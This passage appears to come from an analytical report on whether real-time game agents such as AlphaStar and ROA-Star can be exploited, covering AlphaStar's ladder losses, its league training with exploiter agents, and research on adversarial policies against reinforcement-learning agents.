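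The agreement with the formula cannot rule out exploits that only some opponents used, because such losses also lower the rating. Suppose a program would normally win 75% of its games, but one opponent in ten has a trick that always works. The program then wins 0.9 × 75% = 67.5% of its games. If its opponents all have about the same rating, an ordinary player about 125 points weaker would be expected to have the same record under the formula. AlphaStar won 68% of its games, so it could easily have had a flaw of this size. We have to look at the games themselves to find one.

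### Early attacks

All the losses below are by the Final snapshots. Liu describes each game in a line or two, which is enough for a rough division of the 29 losses:

| What seems to have decided the game | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attack from buildings near AlphaStar's base | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| An odd mistake later in the game | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Lost battles or a weaker economy | 1 | 7 | 0 |

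Some games could go in more than one row, and Liu set out to criticise AlphaStar, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. The Zerg agent's losses are much stranger than the Terran agent's, most of which look ordinary. In one Terran loss, a Grandmaster Protoss player retreated in front of the agent's advancing army, cut off its reinforcements and attacked from the sides. Another was against a Zerg player Liu calls "Sierra" and describes as the best in the world, probably the Finnish champion Serral.

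Many of the early attacks were cannon rushes. A Protoss player secretly builds a pylon, which supplies power, near the opponent's base, and then builds cannons around it. The cannons cannot move, but they shoot anything nearby, so the attacker can build more of them closer to the base. The defender has to find and destroy the buildings before they are finished.

AlphaStar had learned to defend against the basic cannon rush. In its 29th Protoss game, a Grandmaster varied the rush slightly by building two pylons in a narrow space with a cannon between them. AlphaStar sent its workers to attack, but they split up among the buildings and failed to stop the cannon. AlphaStar held out for a while with an immortal and two defensive buildings, until two enemy oracles killed all its workers. In the 24th game, another Grandmaster blocked a path with three pylons, built a cannon behind them and wiped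 out AlphaStar's workers.

The Zerg agent did worse. It lost its last game to a Grandmaster who built cannons at the agent's second base, where the agent's workers wandered around while many of them died. A Master-level player beat it the same way in game 20. It survived one cannon rush, in game 23, because it had built two more bases elsewhere and its opponent was slow to expand.

Liu's descriptions mention early cannons in nine games, of which AlphaStar won two. It won 21 of its other 27 games against Protoss players. If cannons made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in 200. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparison comes from looking for patterns after the fact and Liu may have left out some failed rushes. Five of the nine players were Grandmasters, but AlphaStar won more than half of its games against Grandmasters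 overall, so their strength does not explain the gap.

Terran and Zerg players had similar success. Terrans hid barracks, which produce soldiers, near AlphaStar's base or built bunkers beside it. Zerg players used spine crawlers, defensive buildings that attack ground units. Counting the cannon rushes, 18 games involved attacks of this kind. AlphaStar won four of them, and 57 of the other 72 games.

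Liu blames poor scouting for several of these losses. The Zerg agent scouted with overlords, which are slow flying units, and never sent a worker to the enemy base. The Terran agent scouted only against other Terrans, by sending a worker around its own base to look for hidden barracks. In game 29, the Zerg agent built a second base without scouting. A Grandmaster Zerg attacked with six zerglings (small, fast soldiers) and six workers that built spine crawlers inside the agent's base, and the game ended quickly.

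AlphaStar also had trouble using what it saw, so better scouting alone would not have been enough. In Protoss game 8, one of its workers saw that a Grandmaster Zerg had not built a second base, which is a common sign of an early attack. AlphaStar also saw three enemy workers leave their base, but it did not prepare and lost to spine crawlers. In Terran game 29, it found the hidden barracks and still lost.

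Early attacks are a normal part of StarCraft, and they beat people too. DeepMind included a cannon rush among the strategies it used to test AlphaStar's robustness. Players who rush on the ladder have probably practised it often, which gives them an advantage over any opponent who has not. Still, these losses look like more than a mismatch in playing styles because they happened so often to AlphaStar, which was otherwise winning nearly 80% of its games.

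The cannon rush is therefore a likely exploit against the Zerg agent, which lost four of the five games in which its opponent built early cannons, including two against Masters players. The case against the Protoss agent is weaker, because it had only three such games and won one. Nobody has published a series in which the same player repeated the rush against either agent.

### Walls, aircraft and long games

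Viewers also reported that AlphaStar handled walls badly. Players often close the entrance to their base with buildings to keep out fast ground units. In Zerg game 27, an unranked Terran did this with supply depots. AlphaStar's zerglings ran back and forth outside, and although AlphaStar was ahead in the middle of the game, it never attacked properly and eventually lost. Liu thinks it had no information about what was behind the wall, because it had not sent an overlord over it. In Terran game 16, AlphaStar's hellions (fast buggies) circled outside a Grandmaster's wall in the same way, but that game seems to have been decided by battles elsewhere.

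Human players build walls against each other for good reason, so building one is not an exploit. Liu describes several Master-level players who left an entrance open and lost. AlphaStar's mistake was to keep trying to get through when it could have looked over the wall, broken it down or used its lead to expand. The loss in game 27 is a good candidate for an exploit, but one game is not enough to show that the wall would work again.

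AlphaStar also sometimes had trouble with its own buildings. In replay 42 of the Mid snapshot's Terran games, it trapped new units behind its factories. Terran factories can fly out of the way, but AlphaStar destroyed one instead and started to rebuild it before the units could leave. The opponent did nothing to cause this mistake, so it was not an exploit.

Two of the Final snapshots' losses involved a mistake that opponents could more easily exploit. Zerg buildings cover the ground around them with a living layer called creep, and Terrans cannot build on it. In games 20 and 26, the Terran agent repeatedly tried to build there anyway. Liu's screenshots from one Terran game show four attempts between 10:49 and 14:30 on the game clock, two to build a new base and two to build a missile turret. An opponent could probably have used creep to delay AlphaStar's expansion. In Zerg game 3, AlphaStar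 tried to build the roach warren, which it needed to produce one of its main soldiers, but a worker was standing in the way. It never tried to build the warren again and lost to a Grandmaster.

Liu's best example of an air attack is Zerg game 28. AlphaStar was close to winning when a Grandmaster Terran player began raiding its bases with a battlecruiser, a large warship that can jump across the map. The raids killed many workers and overlords, and the player used the time to build more battlecruisers. AlphaStar had no effective response and even flew its unarmed overlords towards them. AlphaStar's Terran agent also lost a game to four tempests, long-range Protoss ships that destroyed its forces one by one from a stronghold near its base.

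But AlphaStar also won games against aircraft. The Zerg agent shot down a battlecruiser in a game it won, and the Protoss and Terran agents both beat Zerg players who used mutalisks, small flying raiders. The battlecruiser raids may have been an exploit of the Zerg agent, but AlphaStar could just as well have lost the tempest game to a strong player with a good plan.

The evidence for a weakness in long games is mixed too. Liu counts AlphaStar's actions in each game, which roughly indicate the game's length because AlphaStar's pace changed little. The Terran agent took about 1,450 actions in an average loss and 860 in an average win. The difference was smaller for Zerg, at 1,070 and 890, and smaller still for Protoss, at 1,050 and 950. Losses may have been longer because AlphaStar plans badly, but weaker opponents also tended to lose their workers early and quit, so the long games were left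 to stronger players. Liu also found that AlphaStar was rarely at a disadvantage in battle once it had a large, mixed army.

The longest Protoss game ended in an obvious mistake. A Master-level Zerg player defended with lurkers, which attack from underground and are invisible without a detector. An observer, a small flying Protoss unit, would have revealed them. AlphaStar could have built one, but it marched its army back and forth for several minutes instead. Liu takes this as a sign that AlphaStar could not reason from the rules of the game, and questions whether it had learned at all that invisible units call for a detector. But AlphaStar had an observer earlier in the game and didn't replace it after the Zerg player killed it, so the flaw may have been narrower than Liu suggests, though still serious.

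In game 26, another long game, a Master-level Terran beat the Zerg agent in a base trade, in which both armies attack the enemy's buildings instead of defending their own. At one point AlphaStar's forces took up 135 units of supply, the game's measure of army and worker numbers, against the Terran's 38. But the Terran destroyed buildings faster and protected the last of his own, while AlphaStar's soldiers wandered around the map. AlphaStar also did not build anything in a hidden corner, which would have kept it in the game. It had probably encountered few base trades. Liu concludes that AlphaStar had not learned how to win at StarCraft, but that goes too far, since its training rewarded winning.

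### MaNa's trick in other hands

Two of the Zerg agent's losses closely resemble MaNa's win in January. In game 22, a Grandmaster Protoss recovered from a poor start by using a warp prism and two archons, powerful Protoss soldiers, to keep AlphaStar's army busy for a long time. Liu compares this to MaNa's strategy. In game 24, a Master-level Protoss first disrupted AlphaStar's second base with a cannon. The player later used a warp prism with two immortals, the same combination MaNa had used, to draw AlphaStar's army away for a long time.

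These games come closer to the definition of an exploit than most of the others. The same harassment worked in both, and each time AlphaStar sent too much of its army after a few units. MaNa had provoked the same mistake in January, so it had persisted despite a change of race and much longer training.

Still, the raids may not have decided either game. The cannon had already damaged AlphaStar's economy in game 24, and Liu does not say how large the armies were before and after the distraction in game 22. The players may have known about MaNa's win, but they could not have been certain that they were playing the same program. Like MaNa, they may have tried a common form of harassment and kept doing it because it worked.

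### What a prepared opponent might have done

The professional player MaNa praised AlphaStar's games in a comment that DeepMind published with the ladder results, but added that "as a pro, I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses". He did not say what they were. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before, according to a Nature article that Scientific American reproduced.

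Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, wrote that the rough consensus he had seen among observers was that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but won through very good mechanics (fast and accurate control). He had expected it to beat everyone in blind games and called that prediction "decidedly wrong". He thought that choosing weaker strategies and carrying them out well was a reasonable way to win at StarCraft. If so, some gaps in AlphaStar's knowledge would rarely matter against an opponent who did not know about them.

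An opponent who recognised AlphaStar would also have known roughly what to expect. The Protoss agent opened with adepts, soldiers that are good at killing workers, and then oracles in 27 of its 30 games. In the other three, one opponent quit immediately and cannon rushes interrupted the opening twice. The Zerg agent built a second base and then ravagers, a kind of mobile artillery, in 28 of its 30 games. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional, called AlphaStar's style "unimaginably unusual" in DeepMind's announcement, while Liu called it dull. They may both be right, since a style that surprises people in their first game can become predictable by the third.

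Ladder opponents had little chance to take advantage of this. Vinyals and colleagues write that their test did "not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play", and they do not report how any one opponent did over several games. Even a short series would have been informative, because AlphaStar lost 32% of its ladder games, and a player with a 32% chance of winning each game would win five in a row only about once in 300 attempts.

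Visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention in Anaheim, could knowingly play AlphaStar on 1 and 2 November 2019. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* describes it as nearly impossible to beat, but that is better evidence of its strength against convention visitors than of whether a professional could learn to exploit it. The replays DeepMind released with its paper come from the ladder, so they contain no games against people who knew from the start that they were playing AlphaStar.

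## How did AlphaStar's training search for weaknesses, and what did it miss?

AlphaStar's training league included agents trained only to find strategies that beat the other agents. In DeepMind's small-scale experiments, adding these agents made the main agents stronger and the league as a whole much harder to beat. The added agents still missed weaknesses that ladder players later found, probably because they were repeatedly reset to the same imitation of human play and had little time to search. DeepMind also tested for remaining weaknesses with opponents trained in much the same way, so the test could miss the same ones.

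### Who plays whom

OpenAI Five practised only against its own current and past versions. For AlphaStar, DeepMind added opponents that tried to expose its flaws instead of learning to beat everybody, and compared them to friends who help someone train for StarCraft.

The league had twelve learning agents, four for each race: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. Each began as a copy of the network that had learned to imitate human players. From time to time, the system saved a frozen copy of a learning agent, which stayed in the league as an opponent. By the end of the 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 of these frozen players. The agents differed mainly in their opponents and in when the system copied or reset them:

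| Agent | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen players; 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and old main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | It keeps learning and never resets |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, and their older copies while it is still weak | When it wins over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | It always resets to the imitation network |
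| League exploiter | All frozen players | When it wins over 70% of games against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps | It has a 25% chance of resetting |

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, calculates from AlphaStar's training speed that 4 billion steps, each one decision by the agent, took about 24 hours. A main exploiter therefore had about a day to find a weakness before it was reset. League exploiters were reset about every two days on average.

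Suppose a Terran main exploiter learns to hide barracks near its opponent's base and begins to beat all three main agents. Once it wins more than 70% of its games, the system adds a frozen copy of it to the league, and the main agents keep playing that copy in training until they learn to stop the attack. The system also resets the exploiter to imitating humans, so its next search may lead to a different weakness. Without the reset, it might keep refining the same attack.

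League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. These strategies can have serious weaknesses, because main exploiters do not train against league exploiters. The strategies are still useful, because a strategy can reveal a flaw in another player without being good in general.

Exploiters learn from wins and losses, so one that loses almost every game has little to learn from. A main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games against the current main agents therefore also practises against older copies of those agents, which are easier to beat.

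### Choosing difficult opponents

With hundreds of frozen players in the league, the system needed a rule for choosing among them. A simple method, fictitious self-play, gives every past player the same chance. In theory this leads to an unexploitable mix of strategies in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. But in practice, Vinyals and colleagues found, it wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. They replaced it with prioritised fictitious self-play, which usually chooses an opponent *i* with probability

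P(i) = (1 − xᵢ)^p / (sum of (1 − x)^p over all available opponents)

Here xᵢ is the agent's win rate against that opponent, and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents. An open-source version of the league, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, uses p = 2. With three opponents, the rule then works as follows:

| Agent's win rate x | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games | Share if the weight were x(1 − x) |
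|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 76% | 21% |

The agent plays about three quarters of its games against the opponent it finds hardest. The last column shows an alternative rule that favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. DeepMind used this rule for main agents that were struggling and for main exploiters that needed easier practice.

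Prioritising difficult opponents matters most for exploits. If a main agent beats 899 frozen players 90% of the time and always loses to one exploiter, its average win rate is still 89.9%. An agent trained only to raise that average would gain almost nothing by fixing the flaw. It would meet the exploiter in about one game in 900 if it chose opponents with equal probability, but in about one game in ten with prioritisation at p = 2.

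As the agent learns to beat the exploiter, that share shrinks, and it reaches zero if the agent wins every time. The agent could then forget its defence. To guard against this, separate programs kept replaying matches between league members and updating the win rates, so an opponent the agent had forgotten how to beat would soon be chosen more often again. The main agents also reserved 15% of their games for exploiters and old main agents that they still struggled against. In DI-engine's version, this part of the schedule checks for strong exploiters first, and for forgotten main agents only if there are none.

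### What human games added

Exploiters can expose a weakness only if they find a strategy that attacks it, and finding strategies in StarCraft by trial and error is very hard. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training will push it back to ground units long before it learns what aircraft can do. OpenAI Five's copies may have given up split-pushing for a similar reason.

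DeepMind used human games to keep agents from abandoning such strategies. It penalized an agent when its action probabilities differed from those of the network trained to imitate human play. If people sometimes built aircraft in a given situation, the penalty encouraged the agent to sometimes build them too.

The main agents also practised specific human strategies. The researchers extracted a summary, called z, from each recorded game. It listed the first 20 buildings and units a player made, and the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. In some training games, a main agent received a randomly chosen z and could earn extra reward for following it. In others, and on the ladder, it was free to choose its own strategy.

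The researchers measured the effect of each use of human data in small-scale experiments. The scores below are Elo ratings, on which a program that never acts scores zero:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

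The agent trained without human data scored lower than StarCraft II's built-in "very easy" bot, which is meant for beginners and scored 418. Without the penalty that kept the agent close to human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the score from imitation alone. Exploiters trained without human data would probably have been far too weak to find useful flaws in the main agents.

But human data can also narrow the search. The penalty favours common human choices over rare ones, and z came from the same human games, so main agents seldom practised strategies that were rare in those games. The recordings came from fairly good players, and the last stage of imitation used only 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200 MMR. A strategy that good players avoid against each other would rarely appear in these recordings, even if it worked well against AlphaStar.

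The summary z also leaves out much of how people play. It can record that a player built a warp prism, but not that they kept flying it in and out of the enemy's base to distract the enemy's army, as MaNa did. An agent could therefore practise against many combinations of units without facing some of the most troublesome ways to use them.

### How much did the exploiters help?

DeepMind tested the league's design by training with and without exploiters. These experiments covered only Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction, and stopped after 10 billion steps. That is a little over two days at AlphaStar's usual training speed, or about a twentieth of the final run.

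| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main exploiters and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

By the paper's rating formula, the total gain of 284 Elo points means winning about 67% of games against a player at the old level. The exploiters therefore made the main agents clearly stronger, even though beating exploiters was not the final goal.

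Relative population performance compares one whole league with another. Each league chooses among its players with the probabilities that make it hardest to beat, much as DeepMind chose MaNa's opponents in December 2018. The score is the first league's expected result against the second, so 50% means they are equally strong. Vinyals and colleagues treat this as a measure of exploitability, but it is much weaker than the exact definition because it considers only opponents already in the other league, which excludes a human with a new idea.

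The rise from 6% to 62% also probably exaggerates how much harder the main agents became to exploit, because a league with exploiters can use them as players in the comparison and switch between specialists. On the ladder, AlphaStar had to use the same main agent for every game it played as a given race.

The Elo ratings avoid this problem, but the test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run. Main agents that had trained with league exploiters had practised against similar opponents, which may have helped them in the test. The larger leagues may also have benefited from more computing power, since every exploiter needs its own processors. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this extra computation as its main reservation about the three agent types.

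In another experiment, the researchers left out the exploiters and changed only how main agents chose opponents:

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, with difficult ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

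The last column is an average over training. At a typical point in training, an agent trained by plain self-play would lose more than half its games to one of its own earlier versions. This weakness barely showed in its Elo rating, which was only 21 points below that of the agent trained with the best method. Playing past versions made agents less likely to forget how to beat them, while playing the latest version sped up learning, so a mixture worked best.

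The speed limits also seem to have affected strategy. When the researchers doubled the number of actions an agent could take, its rating fell from 1,540 to 1,411, and with no limit it fell to 1,392. They suggest that faster agents may have spent their training perfecting battles instead of learning varied strategies. This fits the suspicion that speed masked strategic weaknesses in the agents that beat TLO and MaNa.

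The full league produced many strategies that countered one another. The researchers counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Most of the league's players were exploiters, but that alone cannot explain such a large difference. Newer main agents usually beat both older main agents and exploiters, as one would expect if they had learned to counter many different specialists.

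### The test with held-out strategies

An agent that beats the league's exploiters may still lose to other opponents, so DeepMind prepared a separate test with 17 strategies, including a cannon rush and an attack with early flying units. For each strategy, the researchers fixed a suitable z and trained agents to follow it, without using exploiters. These agents never joined the main league, so AlphaStar could not learn from playing them.

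Over the 44 days, the main agents beat a growing share of the held-out strategies. One caption in the paper describes the opposite trend, but the chart's label and the main text show that this is a mistake. The result is good evidence that the main agents learned more than how to beat particular opponents. If they had only memorised how to beat each exploiter, they should not have improved steadily against agents they had never played.

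However, the test set a fairly low bar. A strategy counted as beaten if the main agents won more than 80 of 160 games against it, so it could win 79 and still count as beaten. If an average human player could win that often against AlphaStar with one plan, that would be a serious weakness.

The test opponents were also trained much like the agents they tested. Both started by imitating the same human games and improved through the same kind of reinforcement learning. A test agent using a cannon rush would probably place its pylons and cannons much as other learned agents did. The main agents may also have practised similar rushes, because they too received strategies from human games. Keeping the test agents out of training therefore didn't necessarily keep out every strategy like theirs.

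In the ladder games, AlphaStar usually lost when opponents built early cannons. Vinyals and colleagues report only the overall share of test opponents that the main agents beat, so the main agents may have lost to the cannon rush in the test as well. Or they may have learned to stop the test agent's version but not the versions that people used.

### Why the exploiters could miss weaknesses

The main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, with fewer flaws to find. But the exploiters could also have become worse at finding the flaws that remained.

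*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence for the second explanation. When this team at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league, the exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent or the league. The researchers suspected that searching freely through all possible strategies becomes too difficult once the main agent is strong. They then trained exploiters to follow particular strategies, including ones the main agent had rarely carried out successfully, and these exploiters were better at finding weaknesses. At least in this league, ordinary exploiters seem to have missed flaws that a more directed search could find.

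But their league was much smaller than AlphaStar's. It ran 2,400 games at once for each learning agent, compared with DeepMind's 16,000, and learned from about a fifth as many steps per second. DeepMind's exploiters may have stayed effective for longer. Han and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's league exploiters kept improving despite their resets, and conclude that an exploiter could become competitive with the main agents within a single training period. But this mainly shows that the exploiters became strong players, which they could do without finding every kind of flaw.

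Han and colleagues' copy of AlphaStar's league gave exploiters too little time to train. It played only Zerg against Zerg and processed training data at about a thirtieth of DeepMind's speed, so giving exploiters as many steps as DeepMind did would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, they could hardly catch up with the main agent, which never reset, and the problem grew worse as training continued. In several runs, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks.

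AlphaStar's exploiters faced a milder form of the same imbalance. By the end, a main agent had trained for 44 days, while a main exploiter still had to start each search from an agent trained by imitation and finish in about a day. That was a lot of practice by human standards. A day of training was about 4 billion steps, which is more than a million games if a game lasts ten minutes and an agent acts about every 370 milliseconds, as AlphaStar did on average.

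Playing so many games does not help much if a strategy fails from the beginning. Training strengthens a plan only after it has led to some wins, and a badly executed cannon rush usually loses. A human can keep practising it because they understand how it ought to work. For the main agents, z partly replaced this understanding by rewarding them for following a strategy before they could win with it. But the exploiters did not use z, as both Tencent teams note. An exploiter was therefore likely to improve whichever attack worked best early on, and another exploiter with the same starting point could easily end up with a similar attack.

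The league could also find a weakness without fixing it completely. A main agent can learn to beat an exploiter's frozen copy without learning to stop every variation of its attack. That would explain why AlphaStar could stop the basic cannon rush on the ladder but lost to a slight variation. This explanation is only plausible, because no one has published an analysis showing whether the league contained that variation.

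DeepMind could have given exploiters longer searches or more varied starting points, but that would have taken considerable computing power. Exploiters already made up nine of the twelve learning agents. Later methods, such as *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), are designed to train exploiters with less data.

### Can exposure replace reasoning?

A LessWrong post, *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), argues that the league had a more basic problem, which was that AlphaStar did not work out what its opponents might do. A human planning an attack can predict that the opponent will probably raid their base, and leave some units at home to defend it. According to the post, AlphaStar could learn this only if other agents in the league raided bases and the agents without defenders began to lose. Covering as many possibilities as people consider would then take more computing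 power than even DeepMind had.

If this is right, AlphaStar should play badly against strategies that never appeared in its league and have trouble changing its plan after scouting something unexpected. MaNa's raids and several of the ladder losses fit this prediction. In one of those losses, AlphaStar saw signs of an early attack but did not prepare for it.

The best reply is the held-out test, in which the main agents improved against opponents they had never met, so they must have learned something that carried over. A network with a memory can also, in principle, learn to recognise signs of an attack and respond to them, without anyone programming it to consider what the opponent might do. Failing to do so in some games does not prove that it cannot learn to.

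Huang and colleagues agreed with part of the criticism. They thought AlphaStar scouted poorly and responded too slowly to changes in its opponent's strategy. But they kept league training and addressed these problems within it. They taught agents to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded them for scouting that improved the prediction. Their agents then responded to opponents more effectively, which suggests that at least some of AlphaStar's difficulties came from what its training rewarded rather than from a fixed limit of learning by exposure.

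In the final ladder results, AlphaStar's Protoss agent won the same share of its games against Zerg as against the other races, and its Terran agent won a larger share against Zerg. These results do not support the LessWrong post's conclusion that both agents were weaker against human Zerg players than against other races. The post argued that they had never practised against a Zerg player who built up for a long game, because AlphaStar's own Zerg agents relied on early attacks.

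The Terran agent's rating against Zerg, adjusted for the strength of its opponents, was 77 points below its overall rating, but a difference that small means little after 15 games. Many of those games ended before the Zerg player could build a late-game army. The agents may have had the gap in experience that the post describes, but too few opponents survived long enough to exploit it.

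## Have other agents for real-time games been exploited?

Other agents have been exploited, often more thoroughly than OpenAI Five or AlphaStar. Researchers have trained programs that beat learned agents for simulated sports, StarCraft II and Street Fighter in roughly nine games out of ten or more, but most of those agents were much weaker than AlphaStar. The best comparison is ROA-Star, a later StarCraft agent that was about as good as leading professionals. Three of these professionals each played the same frozen version 20 times. It won 32 of the 60 games, but its results got worse as they learned how it played.

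### Winning without standing up

An adversarial policy is a policy that an algorithm has trained to beat one fixed victim. A month after the Arena, *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) described such attacks on agents controlling simulated robots. In one contest, You Shall Not Pass, a human-shaped robot tries to run across a finish line while another tries to block it. The victims had learned by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

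The attacker could play against the victim as often as it liked, but had no access to the inside of its network. Freezing the victim makes the attacker's task much simpler. In a two-player game, the next state s′ depends on the current state s and on both players' actions. If the victim's policy π never changes, its actions become part of how the game responds, and the attacker faces a one-player problem:

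P(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of π(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here a is the attacker's action, b is the victim's, and T gives the probability of each next state under the game's physics. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for a best response, with wins rewarded and losses and draws penalized. The search took 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim's training, and ran in about eight hours on four processor cores.

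The normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the attacker stopped it in 86%. The attacker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

A blocker that moved at random and another that did not move each won less than 1% of their games, so the runner could cope with some very unfamiliar opponents. The attacker's training had found a behaviour that the runner could not cope with.

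To find out how the attacker won, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's inputs with a typical starting position and left everything else unchanged:

| Blocker | Blocker's wins against the normal runner | Blocker's wins against a runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | At most 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against the normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the attacker. The attacker therefore won because of what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. This demonstrates an exploit more clearly than either of the human cases because the attack was repeatable, stopped working when the researchers removed the mistake, and did not work against a runner without the flaw.

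The method worked less well in other contests. In sumo wrestling between human-shaped robots, a player that falls over loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than the best normal opponents did. It did even worse with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker needs control over many of the victim's inputs, and the four-legged robot's joints supply only 15, compared with 24 for the human-shaped one. By that reasoning, agents for StarCraft and Dota would be very vulnerable, because they receive thousands of inputs. But the two kinds of robot also differ in other ways that might explain the results, such as how easily they fall over.

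More training protected the runner only temporarily. Practice against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. But a runner that practised only against the attacker forgot how to get past the normal blocker, and one that practised against both still lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first attacker had. They found it encouraging that the new attacker at least had to interfere physically, by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

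Later work extended both the attacks and the defences. *Defending against adversarial policies* describes repeated rounds of defence and attack in You Shall Not Pass that kept producing new behaviours, including a blocker that did the splits. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) added a second network that predicts the victim's next actions for the attacker. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) applied the attack to teams of agents that see only part of the game, and *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced attacks through a neutral third party.

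### An attack on StarCraft II agents

*Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) described the first attack on a StarCraft II agent. The target agent beat each of the game's seven built-in bots more than 94% of the time, which is a low standard compared with AlphaStar's. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent, they had a network that beat the built-in "elite" bot 90% of the time after only imitating human games. The target agent also played a simpler game than AlphaStar did. It played Zerg against Zerg on a small training map and chose among 165 macro actions, each of which combines several ordinary commands.

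As in the robot contests, the attacker could play against the frozen victim but could not see its network or its view of the game. It did have one extra piece of information, which was the victim's reward at every moment. During training, both players earned small rewards for killing enemies and collecting resources, as well as larger ones for winning. The attacker learned to maximise

V(attacker) − V(victim)

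where V is the total reward a player can expect from then on. The older method maximises only the first term. If one player's gain were always the other's loss, the two goals would be equivalent. In this version of StarCraft, however, an attacker can earn rewards by gathering minerals without harming its opponent at all.

After about 1.05 million training iterations, the new attacker won 98% of its games, compared with 31% for the older method. A third attacker tried only to reduce the victim's reward and never won or drew a game. The two bases are far apart, so by the time this attacker could reach the victim, only the victim had an army.

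Guo and colleagues then trained the victim for up to 2.2 million more iterations, half of the games against an attacker and half against a normal opponent. These are the shares of games that each version won or drew:

| Victim | Against the new attacker | Against the older attacker | Against another ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 64% | 47% |
| Retrained against the new attacker | 89% | 99% | 87% |
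| Retrained against the older attacker | 4% | 87% | – |

Retraining protected the victim well against the attacker it practised against, but practice against the older attacker barely helped against the new one. These tests also used only existing attackers. In the robot contests, the repairs failed when the researchers trained a fresh attacker against the repaired victim. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, later proposed a defence for two-player games with a mathematical proof.

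It is doubtful that the StarCraft attack was an exploit, because the attacker may simply have been the better player. Retraining nearly doubled the victim's success against an ordinary agent, which suggests that the victim still had a lot to learn about the game in general. The attacker also avoided defeat in 92% of its games against an agent it had not trained against. An attacker trained only against a weaker victim still beat the full-strength one 90% of the time.

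Guo and colleagues repeated the hiding test. A victim that could not see the new attacker won or drew 24% of its games, up from 2% when it could. The attacker still won the rest, and they acknowledge that it may win through a stronger policy rather than by confusing its victim. The result is hard to interpret because a StarCraft player who cannot see the enemy is badly handicapped against any opponent. The older attacker looks more like an exploit, since the victim won 18% of its games when it could see that attacker and 65% when it could not.

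Guo and colleagues also built a victim that chose at random between two policies before each game, and their attack still worked. DeepMind similarly gave TLO and MaNa a different agent in every game, but the professionals met each agent only once, whereas Guo and colleagues' attacker had trained against the mixture.

The new method also exposed a flaw in the rules of sumo with four-legged robots, where a player who falls out of the ring without touching the opponent gets a draw. The attacker learned to jump out and avoided defeat in about 88% of games. More training could hardly help the victim, because the attacker was exploiting the rule rather than a mistake by the victim.

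### Professionals against ROA-Star

Several groups have used league training to build StarCraft agents since AlphaStar, and the strongest claims are about two of these agents. One is StarCraft Commander, which Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. It beat Grandmasters in test matches and top professionals at a live event. Its skill is hard to compare with AlphaStar's, because it had no speed limit and, according to Huang and colleagues, acted much faster than people can. Its matches were also short, so its opponents had little time to study it.

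Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem when they tested their agent, ROA-Star. It played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction. Its main agent had trained for 50 days and 44 billion steps, about a quarter as many steps as AlphaStar's. The researchers invited three professionals to play 20 games each against the final version and encouraged them to try different ways to find its weaknesses.

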